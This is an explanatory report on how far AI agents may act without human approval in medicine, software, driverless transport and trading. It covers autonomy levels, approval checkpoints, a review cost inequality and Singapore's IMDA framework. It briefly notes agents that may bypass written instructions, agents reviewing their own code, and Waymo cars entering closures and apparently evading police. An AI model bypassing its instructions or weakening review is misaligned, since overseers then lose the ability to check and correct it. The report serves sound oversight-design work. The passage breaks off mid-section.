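# How much AI agents may decide on their own in different sectors, and why medicine keeps a human in charge

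## What autonomy means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, for instance by sending an order or changing a record. A system that looks up a patient's last blood test, compares it with the prescription and sends a new order to the pharmacy is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about a drug is not. How much an agent may do before a person has to step in varies widely by sector, and medicine is among the fields where people insist most firmly that a human stay in charge.

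The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes examples from both ends of the range of autonomy. It describes an agent at the software company Dayos that resets employees' passwords with no engineer involved. It also lists final decisions in healthcare among the actions for which organisations should consider requiring human approval. Explaining this difference requires a few terms that people in the field use loosely, and sometimes in contradictory ways.

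### Capability, reach and autonomy

The word "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents*. They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that renewed prescriptions by following a fixed script might count as an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's. IMDA acknowledges the lack of consensus and instead describes common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

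Under any definition of autonomy, it helps to distinguish three properties of an agent. Capability is how well it does the task, reach is the set of tools and records it can access, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement.

This report follows *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) in treating an agent's autonomy as a choice that developers make. Autonomy here does not mean free will. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, also states that it uses the term for technical automation and not "independent volition". Medical ethics uses the word differently, for a patient's right to decide about their own care.

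Feng and colleagues call reach "agency", and IMDA calls it "action-space". Feng and colleagues distinguish it from autonomy by comparing two agents. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day in the background unwatched, has little reach and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has a web browser, a code editor and a file system, but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback, has a lot of reach but little autonomy.

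Capability is more easily confused with autonomy, because people assume that an agent able to do a task is also allowed to do it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the oil company ExxonMobil, compares agents with employees, who may be able to do a job and still need a manager's approval first. Under the framework, an organisation rates what the agent can do, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy, and then decides how much autonomy it can accept given the risk. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, where a person starts every task, the agent should not be used without a redesign. Zheng and colleagues applied this to one of their own data engineering agents, rating its capability high and deliberately setting its autonomy lower. The upper limit is not strict, because the framework also accepts that a weaker system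 may get more freedom within a very narrow task.

### Five levels, one prescription

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user, meaning whoever made the request. To see how the levels differ, suppose a patient has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for two years and his prescription is about to run out. He needs a renewal, which is a new authorisation to continue a medicine already prescribed. (A refill uses an authorisation that is still valid.) Utah has opened this kind of task, prescribing, to AI in live trials. The user here is a clinician, a person licensed to diagnose or treat. At all five levels, the agent is equally capable and can read the chart, message the patient and send the order.

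At level 1 the clinician is an *operator* who directs the work and makes the decisions. She asks the agent for the last few readings, judges whether the kidney test is recent enough, and writes the order or accepts the agent's wording. The agent may offer suggestions, but it does nothing else unless she requests or approves it. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes work that requires a lot of expertise and where someone has to answer for errors.

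At level 2, she is a *collaborator* and shares the work with the agent. The agent pulls the lab results while she phones the patient about the dizziness he mentioned last time, and both of them add to the same draft. They need a shared view of their progress and a way to pass control back and forth, which an operator can do without. Either side can plan and carry out steps, but she can rewrite the draft or take it over at any moment, so she can always stop the order.

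A *consultant*, at level 3, no longer works on the draft herself. The agent plans the renewal, gathers nearly all the facts and asks her for what the chart does not hold, such as whether a fall last winter means this patient should run a slightly higher blood pressure. It then works her answer into the order. She can pause the agent and ask for changes, but she may not be able to take over and edit the order herself. Who decides is unclear at this level, because the agent picks the course and she shapes it. A good deal depends on whether the agent asks her the right question at the right time.

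Level 4, with the clinician as *approver*, deserves the most attention in medicine because it covers two quite different arrangements. The agent gathers the facts and decides on the renewal by itself. It contacts her only if it gets stuck or if the next action needs her signature, and a setting determines which actions do. If the setting is "every order", she reviews each renewal and can stop any of them. If it is "any change of dose, or any reading above 160", ordinary renewals go out without review, and she can stop only the orders that reach her. Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They list as open problems how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping and how an agent can tell which actions are consequential when nobody has told it.

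At level 5 the clinician is an *observer*. The agent gathers the facts, decides and sends the order. She can read the log, but she cannot stop this one patient's renewal. Her only control is an emergency switch that shuts down the agent, which stops everyone else's renewals too. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions in sealed environments where mistakes cannot affect anything outside, and in work where developers can show that human intervention makes the result worse.

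A real service can also operate at several levels of autonomy at once. The same agent could look for expiring prescriptions on its own all night and still need a signature for each order. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, makes this point about laboratories. One system runs an instrument around the clock on a fixed protocol, while another plans new experiments but needs a person to move the materials, so no single number can describe the autonomy of both.

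The same level number does not mean the same thing on every scale either. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, uses three levels. At the top level, "fully autonomous operation", the agent still hands exceptions to a human. On the five-level scale from Feng and colleagues, a human who handles exceptions is an approver, so a medical paper can call an agent fully autonomous when their scale would put it one level below the top.

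### Before, during or after

A person can step in at different points in an agent's work. Under an approval rule, a person must accept each action before it takes effect. Under escalation, the agent handles ordinary cases alone and passes the others to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists both among the common patterns, along with a third in which the agent acts but a person inspects the results before the agent commits them or continues. In an audit, a person checks all or some of the agent's actions after they have taken effect. IMDA mentions such audits for agents that need no approval while they work.

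An operator, as a rule, approves the agent's actions beforehand. So does an approver in the strict version of that level, where the clinician signs every order. In the looser version, the agent escalates only some decisions to the clinician. Collaborators and consultants are in touch with the agent so often that they give approval as part of the conversation. An observer can only audit the agent's work, though a clinic can add audits at any other level.

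Escalation depends on something detecting that a case is unusual. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses the term for cases where the agent itself judges that it should not continue, as distinct from a checkpoint, which is a fixed pause at a given step however confident the agent is. Other designs escalate on fixed triggers. For the blood-pressure patient, a rule that halts the renewal whenever the potassium result in the chart is out of range will work even if the agent is confidently wrong, but a threshold on the agent's own confidence will not.

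Auditing an agent's actions afterwards gives a person control only if the actions can still be undone. Dayos, the company in IMDA's guidance, sorted its IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 percent, such as password resets, go through automatically, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Another 30 percent wait for an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the last 10 percent, which includes security changes. Auditing every two weeks is acceptable here because Dayos can reverse every action in the automatic group. A wrong prescription renewal is also easy to cancel before the patient collects it, but an audit every two weeks could find the error after the patient had taken the tablets for two weeks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes telling a person about an irreversible action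 afterwards as notification rather than control.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It proposes requiring human decisions at defined points, based on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and relaxing this requirement as the agent proves reliable.

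### Why "human in the loop" is too vague

The usual phrase, "human in the loop", does not specify which of these arrangements is meant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three traditions. In aviation, the human is the operator who must prevent accidents; in autonomous weapons, the person who authorises a consequential act; and in machine learning, the person whose responses help to train the model. A clinician who corrects an agent's notes to improve its next version is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but she may have had no say over any prescription.

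Technical papers are no more consistent in how they use "human in the loop". In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a human in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs, while a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in for exceptions. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human in the loop" for a system in which the AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively. Its preferred term for a system in which the human keeps the final decision is "AI in the loop". A hospital that promises a human in the loop could therefore mean that a doctor signs every renewal or that a doctor sees one in fifty, and either meaning would fit a published definition.

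Human oversight also depends on what the person sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps. Showing the person every step may not help either, because they may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A doctor who approved the clinic's renewal protocol in January is in some sense in the loop, but she will not notice a March order for 100 milligrams that should have been for 10. A limit that an outsider could check has to be more specific, such as requiring a licensed prescriber to see the readings and the proposed dose, and to accept or reject the order before it goes to the pharmacy.

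### Autonomy and reach on two axes

The five levels hold reach constant, which makes them easier to explain but leaves out half of the design. Safin and Balta, writing in May 2026 about public bodies and other regulated settings, put autonomy on one axis and reach, which they too call agency, on the other. They adapt their autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues but let the observer intervene, whereas the original observer can only switch the agent off.

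The reach axis has five steps. At the lowest, an agent can only reason over text that someone gives it, such as a pasted medication list. At the second, it has safe local tools, such as a dose calculator, and at the third it can read outside records but not change them. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft order in the chart. At the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, and an order sent to the pharmacy belongs at or near this step. Safin and Balta stress that reversibility is a property of the action. A doctor's signature authorises an order but does not make it easier to undo if it is wrong.

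Two of Safin and Balta's examples apply well to a clinic. A "supertool" has great reach but little autonomy. It can send any order, but only when the clinician tells it to. An "autonomous monitor" has great autonomy but little reach. It reads every patient's results overnight and posts a list of overdue renewals, but it cannot alter any records. Safin and Balta consider both workable under strict rules. They regard the combination of great reach and great autonomy as the hardest to justify, and an agent that renews prescriptions from start to finish has both.

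Safin and Balta treat the two axes, autonomy and reach, as separate choices that constrain each other. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to correct it, so the less it should be able to affect. Designers can therefore make an agent safer by limiting its reach instead of adding a reviewer, for example by holding each order as a draft before it becomes final. The argument is plausible but not based on measurements. Safin and Balta call their curves qualitative, and their two worked examples are a tool for sorting an office's incoming documents and one for matching projects to public funding. In the sorting tool, a person approved every item at first. Once the classifier had become accurate enough, the tool escalated only the doubtful ones. Whether a clinic could do the same depends on how much harm an error could cause there.

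### Who sets the limit

A designer can build a limit into the software. For example, the ordering tool might accept only the drug and dose already on file, so the agent cannot change a dose. For higher-risk actions, IMDA recommends hard limits like this over written instructions to the model, which an agent may bypass or "forget". The designer can also remove such a limit in the next update.

Users can also set limits, within what the designer allows. A shopper can require approval for purchases above a certain sum, and a clinic could ask to see every renewal for patients over 80. Users can later loosen the limits they set, for example when they are busy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) starts with the question of how much autonomy people grant their agents.

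The law works differently, because neither designer nor user can waive it. It can restrict reach, as data protection rules do when they close off certain records, and it can restrict autonomy by reserving a decision for a human. These limits apply however capable the agent is, so a better model does not automatically loosen them. But a statute cannot stop an order as a locked tool can, so someone still has to build the pause that the law requires. A clinic may set stricter rules than the law, but where the law requires a licensed prescriber to authorise each renewal, the clinic cannot lawfully configure the software to make the prescriber an observer instead of an approver.

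## Why the right degree of autonomy differs between kinds of work

Which tasks an agent may do alone depends on more than its error rate. An agent that makes mistakes 1% of the time is useful for filing email but dangerous for choosing patients' drugs. Seven properties of the work explain most of the difference, and most of them can be included in a rough calculation of when human review is worthwhile.

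### Seven properties of a task

The right degree of autonomy depends most obviously on how severe a mistake would be. IMDA contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. A wrong payment can lose a company a lot of money, while a summary that omits a remark wastes a minute of somebody's time. Severity can vary just as much within one clinic, where the same agent might misspell a name in a reminder or order ten times the right dose.

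Reversibility matters almost as much. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it, but nobody can take back an email that an outside client has read. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for fully undoing an action. Someone must have saved the earlier state, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An order can meet all three while it is a draft, but it fails the last one once the pharmacy has received it. Waghmare and Sufi also found that restoring an old copy of a file can erase what a colleague has written since. Similarly, a clinic that restored Monday's version of a chart could lose an allergy that a nurse added on Tuesday.

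Some mistakes show before they do harm. Safin and Balta describe a document-sorting tool whose items all went to people who would notice a misdirected letter, which was part of the case for letting it send most items without approval. But a blood-pressure dose that is slightly too high may cause no symptoms until the patient stands up and falls. Visibility also affects how many errors a reviewer catches. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a small experiment, planted errors in client briefs drafted by an AI model. The check caught 89 percent of the errors that used another company's figure, which left a visible duplicate in the draft, compared with 44 to 67 percent for other kinds.

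The effort needed to check an agent's work also varies. Automated tests can check a code change in seconds, but a clinician checking a recommendation to start a blood thinner has to reread the chart and weigh the risks, which takes nearly as long as deciding from scratch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI that writes, defends and attacks software, treats a reliable independent check as one of the main reasons to allow more autonomy. But a test suite finds only the faults its writers thought of, and it can pass even when they specified the wrong behavior.

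Waiting for a person can do harm. A security agent that detects a flood of fraudulent logins has to slow them down within seconds, while a change to the login code can wait a few days. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If there is too little time for review, a person cannot approve each action, so the organisation must either let the agent act within limits set in advance or not use it for that task. Most prescription renewals are less urgent, but a patient who has run out of tablets cannot wait a week for approval.

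An agent's errors can also spread. A tired doctor who misreads a unit harms one patient, and the doctor in the next room will probably read it correctly. An agent with the same misreading built in will repeat the error in every clinic where it is used. Errors can also spread within a single job. In IMDA's example, an invented inventory figure leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

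The last property is who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. A shopper who lets an agent spend 50 dollars without asking her risks her own money, so she can decide how much risk to accept. A clinic that lets an agent renew prescriptions without review saves staff time, but its patients suffer the side effects of a wrong dose. When others bear the loss, whoever chooses the degree of autonomy has a reason to set it too high.

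### When review is worth its cost

Suppose an agent takes a wrong action with probability p, and a wrong action does harm H on average. If it acts alone, its expected loss is pH. Now add a reviewer who puts right a share d of the wrong actions. The ones she misses still cost p(1 − d)H. She also spoils a share f of the right actions, for instance by cancelling a sound order, and each spoiled action does harm K, which adds (1 − p)fK. Her time costs c and the delay costs w. Review is worth having if the total loss with her is smaller than the loss without her, which simplifies to:

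pdH > (1 − p)fK + c + w

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs.

Calculations of this kind are decades old. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed one for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for faults, based on each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the benefits and harms of their decisions, and how often faults occur. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) had already derived how probable a disease must be before a doctor should order a test, and how probable before the doctor should treat without testing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proved a simpler form of the review inequality for software that reads financial documents. It leaves out delay and spoiled actions, though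 it says that real use may need to include them. It also concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every item the software reads, because errors in some items do far more harm than errors in others.

Human oversight can make an agent's actions worse, and this is the easiest of its effects to forget. In the experiment *Putting a human in the loop*, people were more willing to rely on an algorithm's predictions when they could adjust them, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

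The table applies the inequality to three cases, using invented numbers in arbitrary units of loss. The blood thinner prevents clots but can cause serious bleeding, so wrongly starting it or wrongly cancelling a start can do grave harm.

| Case | p | H | d | f | K | c | w | Harm prevented | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested code change | 0.05 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2.5 | 20 |
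| Blood-pressure renewal | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 200 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Starting a blood thinner | 0.03 | 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 5,000 | 30 | 5 | 750 | 132 |

Reviewing the code change is clearly wasteful because it costs 20 and even a perfect reviewer would prevent a loss of only 5. Training better reviewers therefore would not help.

Whether to review the renewal is a closer decision. Review prevents a loss of 10 but causes a loss of about 16, including 4 from sound renewals that the reviewer spoils. Review would be worthwhile if the reviewer caught just over 80 percent of the errors instead of half, or if the agent's error rate were 1.6 percent instead of 1 percent, so two clinics with slightly different patients could reasonably choose differently.

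On these numbers, review is worthwhile only for the blood thinner, though by a wide margin. But the result depends heavily on d, the share of errors the reviewer corrects. If d is only 5 percent, review prevents a loss of 75 but causes a loss of 132. The break-even point is just under 9 percent. Below it, a doctor's review does more harm than good, because the few errors she corrects do not make up for the sound decisions she overturns and the time she spends. Researchers have measured d by giving clinicians wrong AI advice.

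Even when reviewers are poor, an agent should not necessarily start blood thinners alone. Its expected loss would still be 1,500 per patient, and the inequality compares only the agent alone and the agent with a reviewer. The doctor could also make the decision herself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task personally, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can abruptly change which option is best. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* limits the machine to advising when nobody can check an action independently and the consequences are severe.

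The inequality also shows why escalation is attractive. Suppose one renewal in ten involves an abnormal lab result, and the agent is wrong in 5 percent of these and about 0.6 percent of the rest, which keeps its overall error rate at 1 percent. Reviewing only the abnormal cases prevents a loss of 50 per case at a cost of about 16. The average loss per renewal, including the cost of review, is 20 with no review, 26 with a review of every order, and 16.6 with a review of only the abnormal cases. This depends on the clinic being able to identify the risky cases in advance.

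Figures for these terms are scarce, but *Counting the Bandages* reports some. Trusting the drafts too readily saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. The experiment's instructions counted each such error as 600 minutes lost, so skipping the checks lost an average of 135 minutes per brief. Skipping them would have saved time overall only if each error lost less than about 95 minutes. The 600 minutes was an assumption and the errors were planted, so the example is more useful for showing how to do the calculation than for deciding what offices should do.

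### Where the calculation breaks down

Many small harms can have the same expected loss as a small chance of one huge harm. Suppose two agents each renew 10,000 prescriptions. The first makes scattered errors in 1 percent of them. The second normally makes no errors, but there is a 1 percent chance that an update will make it get all 10,000 wrong. The expected number of wrong renewals is 100 for both, so expected loss does not distinguish them. An audit would soon find the first agent's errors, and the clinic could correct them. The second agent would pass every audit until a bad update caused it to harm all the patients at once.

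One response is to rule out some errors altogether. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of a law firm that treats an untraceable citation as a "red line", which no saving of lawyers' time can offset. The paper acknowledges that this is a choice of values. It seems sensible for disasters, because multiplying a tiny, unknown probability by an enormous harm can produce almost any answer.

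More review can be justified when errors spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book that treats approval as a cost-minimisation problem, gives an example in which the expected harm of an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it. The cheapest policy is to review nothing if errors do not spread, but to review about a fifth of the actions if an error in one unreviewed action can carry over into the next.

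The formula also needs a value for p, and often nobody has one. *Counting the Bandages* suggests dropping review after a run of consecutive clean audits. The number required is roughly 3 divided by the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If the true error rate were exactly at that limit, a clean run that long would happen only about 5 percent of the time. In the invented renewal case the limit is 1.6 percent, so the clinic needs about 190 clean audits. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent would be good enough to act alone, but it would pass this test only about 15 percent of the time. The blood thinner case requires about 560 clean audits, and a disaster that must not happen more than once in a million actions requires three million.

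Even a well-measured p can change, because a new version of the model may be better or worse than the one the clinic audited. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also covers whether an attacker can shape what the agent reads, since past error rates are a poor guide to what happens under attack.

The benefit of human review and the delay it causes also vary. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* warns against assuming that review improves safety by a fixed factor, because the share of errors people catch depends on their workload, their incentives and how common errors are. The review policy also affects how much delay each check causes. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers with a queue of other work, where each extra minute spent on one draft holds up everything behind it. If a clinic orders its doctors to check more renewals, each check holds up more patients, because more are waiting. *Builder,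 Defender, Breaker* hypothesizes, but has not tested, that at high volume, letting agents act within limits and auditing a sample of their actions will catch more errors than requiring approval of every action.

Finally, a loss counts the same in the sum no matter who suffers it, and the sum leaves out patients' rights, such as the right to a say in the decision.

### Limits on actions or limits on sectors

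These properties belong to actions, so a rule for a whole sector, such as "AI in healthcare needs a human in charge", seems to target the wrong thing. Hospitals also book appointments, reorder gloves and answer questions about parking. A retailer, in a sector that few people think of as dangerous, may have an agent that can permanently delete customer records. Within software security, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* likewise argues that asking whether an AI tester should be autonomous is the wrong question, because the answer depends on whether it is attacking an isolated copy of a system or the live one. Dayos took the same approach, sorting its IT requests by type instead of setting one level of autonomy for the whole department.

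The best argument for sector rules is that they are easier to enforce. An inspector can tell whether a building is a hospital, but classifying actions takes judgement, and people who share a set of definitions still disagree. Waghmare and Sufi drew up a register of 536 tools that agents can use, sorted into five classes by how far someone can undo their effects. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance and rated 148 tools. Only 75 of the ratings matched the register, and 67 of the others were stricter. Some of the differences depended on whether to count outsiders who might have seen the change, and on who could reverse it. If a scheme's own designers get such inconsistent ratings, a company that wants its agent classed as low-risk will have plenty of room to argue. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "low" or "high" on its criteria, and concedes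 that this makes organisations harder to compare.

The risk of an action such as booking an appointment also depends on the sector. IMDA points out that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health. Postponing a scan for suspected cancer by a month could be disastrous, while the same delay to a dental cleaning is a nuisance. A scheme based on actions would need to put these in different classes, and would then be taking much of the sector into account anyway.

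The objection is right about where the reasons for a limit lie, but a regulator still needs a rule it can check. A rule can meet both concerns if it applies to a specific action that leaves a record. For example, requiring a prescriber to accept each order does not affect the parking questions, and an inspector can check compliance by comparing the pharmacy's records with the clinic's. The default for actions nobody has classified yet can then depend on the sector. Waghmare and Sufi's software has a similar default, putting a tool in the most restrictive class unless it has trustworthy information about that tool.

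### How Singapore's framework chooses checkpoints

Singapore's guidance mixes the two approaches. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), called it the first framework in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises using agents. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. In October the government added a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) linked the kit to reports of agents acting in unintended ways.

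Under the framework, an organisation first judges the likelihood that an agent will go wrong (p) and how bad the result would be (H). An agent is more likely to go wrong if its task is complex, if it chooses its own steps or if it is exposed to outside systems. The impact is larger if the domain tolerates little error, if the agent can change records as well as read them, or if its changes are hard to reverse. IMDA gives no formula or numerical thresholds.

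The organisation then picks the points at which a person must approve. IMDA suggests four kinds:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, anything that may trigger legal liability, and final decisions in high-risk domains such as healthcare or law.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making payments or sending messages.
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
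- Anything the user has asked to approve.

Most of these apply to actions, but the first includes a rule for a whole sector. Under the framework, any final decision in healthcare is high-stakes, whether it concerns a blood thinner or a skin cream. The framework does not define "final decision", so a hospital has to work out whether a routine prescription renewal is one. Letting users set checkpoints makes sense when they bear the loss, as shoppers do, but in a clinic the user is usually the clinician, and the patient bears the loss.

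IMDA uses CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, as its example of checkpoints in a working product. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. Approval to run a system command can last for a whole project, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the user already allowed. Users can loosen the defaults for low-risk projects, so they get fewer requests and are more likely to read the ones that remain.

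IMDA also recommends auditing the reviewers by tracking how long they take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. A low rejection rate may mean that the reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the agent is good. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests telling these apart by comparing the rejection rate with the agent's measured error rate. If a renewal agent is wrong 1 percent of the time and a doctor has accepted 1,000 orders in a row, she has probably missed about ten errors. Planting known errors among the orders would measure d directly.

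The IMDA framework is weaker on the harm that delay can cause. It recommends blocking an action by default if no human approver is reachable. That is sensible when the action is making a payment or deleting a database, but blocking a prescription renewal on a holiday weekend could leave a patient without tablets. IMDA's list of risk factors does not include this kind of harm.

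## How limits are set in software, transport, finance, law and warfare

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study of how people use its agents. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the interface that other businesses use to build Claude into their products. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending an email. The researchers couldn't read the traffic themselves because of privacy rules, so Claude labelled each call by field of work, rated its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and noted whether a person or a safeguard seemed to be involved.

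Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, far more than any other field. Tan, in *Half the AI Agent Market Is One Category*, cites the study's chart, which shows 49.7 percent for software, 1 percent for healthcare and 0.9 percent for legal work. Cosmic, a software vendor, also reports 9.1 percent for back-office automation and 4 percent for finance and accounting.

About 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the calls, but that is an upper estimate. When Anthropic checked a sample of Claude's labels, "no human involved" was nearly always correct, while "human involved" was sometimes wrong. So at least a quarter of the calls probably ran with no one involved.

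Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared irreversible. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the study counts individual calls rather than whole jobs. If a prescribing agent reads a chart 20 times and then sends one order to the pharmacy, only about 5 percent of its calls are hard to undo, but the order is the one call that can hurt the patient.

The study has other gaps, most of which Anthropic lists. It covers one company's models over a few months. It cannot distinguish a real action from a test, and it misses any review that happens later in a customer's own system, so a hospital agent could look fully autonomous in this data even if a doctor must sign every order. The study also cannot explain why healthcare's share is so small. Hospitals may be cautious or bound by law, or they may buy agents built on other models. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) instead examines 177,000 tools that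 developers have published for agents to use. This covers more than one company's customers, but a published tool may never be used.

Anthropic also concluded that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its best evidence comes from its coding product, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns rather than 5 percent, so they seem to have replaced approval with monitoring. Anthropic concedes that doctors may be slower to do the same because their agents' work is harder to check than code.

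### Software owners decide for themselves

No general law requires a person to review code before it runs. Whoever controls the shared code, usually a company or the maintainers of an open-source project, sets the limit on what an agent may do alone. A coding agent typically submits its change as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the shared version. Automated tests run on the proposal and a reviewer approves it. If the merged change causes trouble, somebody reverts it.

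On September 1, 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub began letting its AI assistant, Copilot, give approvals that count towards the number a project requires, so the reviewer of a code change no longer has to be human. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. If anyone changes the code after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses. A clinic would want the same rule if someone edited the dose on an order after it was signed.

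Meta has gone further with a system called RADAR, which scores the risk of each code change, merges the safer ones automatically and sends the rest to people. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that RADAR has merged hundreds of thousands of changes, and that engineers later reverted these at a third of the rate of other changes. The comparison favours RADAR because it handles the changes that were least likely to fail. A more useful result is that Meta saw no loss of safety when it raised the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, which let more changes through. Few sectors can loosen a limit this easily and measure the effect. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes how PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has since adopted an open-source version that can approve changes by PyTorch's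 maintainers.

Many software projects review much less than their rules might suggest. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61 percent. AI alone reviewed most of the rest, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16 percent of the total.

In the same data, among projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the people's. Most of the people's work also went without human review, so the comparison does not suggest a collapse of oversight. The reviewers' comments did differ, with about a quarter of human comments on agents' work being instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2 percent on people's work.

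Software projects that merge some changes without review seem to do so selectively. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that such projects skipped review for 69 percent of agents' changes to tests, 41 percent of their restructurings of existing code and 25 percent of their bug fixes. This fits the idea that people save their attention for riskier changes, though the study was observational. Similarly, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* found human approval in 36 percent of the agent workflows it collected, mostly where an action was destructive, involved money, or affected live systems or outsiders.

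Limited capacity to review code also pushes companies to let agents decide more. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey in which 45 percent of engineers and managers called review capacity their biggest bottleneck, and 47 percent said their organisations use agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 14 percent reported clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the bottleneck figure deserves some suspicion. Still, an agent that misinterprets a task when writing code may repeat the mistake when reviewing it.

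Reversal has limits too, since restoring the old code does not recover customer data that the new code has already leaked.

### Driverless cars need permission for each kind of road

A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet every second, too fast for a person to approve each lane change, so people set its limits in advance. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless testing and for public use, and it can limit where and in what conditions the cars may drive. The car drives itself, but the company must keep a communication link to it so that remote staff can help when it gets stuck.

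The DMV tightened this limit in November 2026 for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. From November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

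Nobody was hurt at the construction site, and Waymo says there was no collision. The DMV acted because the problem had recurred. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and that the DMV's earlier restrictions and the company's corrections had not prevented a repeat. The freeway restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

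Waymo's cars all run the same software, so when three of them make the same mistake in one place, the others probably would too. Waymo seems to have accepted this reasoning, because it also stopped freeway driving outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas.

The order did not apply to city streets, even though they have far more pedestrians. The DMV was responding to a specific failure on a specific kind of road, and because the permit was divided by road type, it could ban the car from that kind of road and leave the rest of the permit in place. A medical regulator who found that an agent mishandled patients with kidney disease could similarly exclude those patients without shutting down the service.

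### Trading firms must be able to stop the machine

The rules written for older share-trading algorithms also apply to newer AI. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size looks like a mistake.

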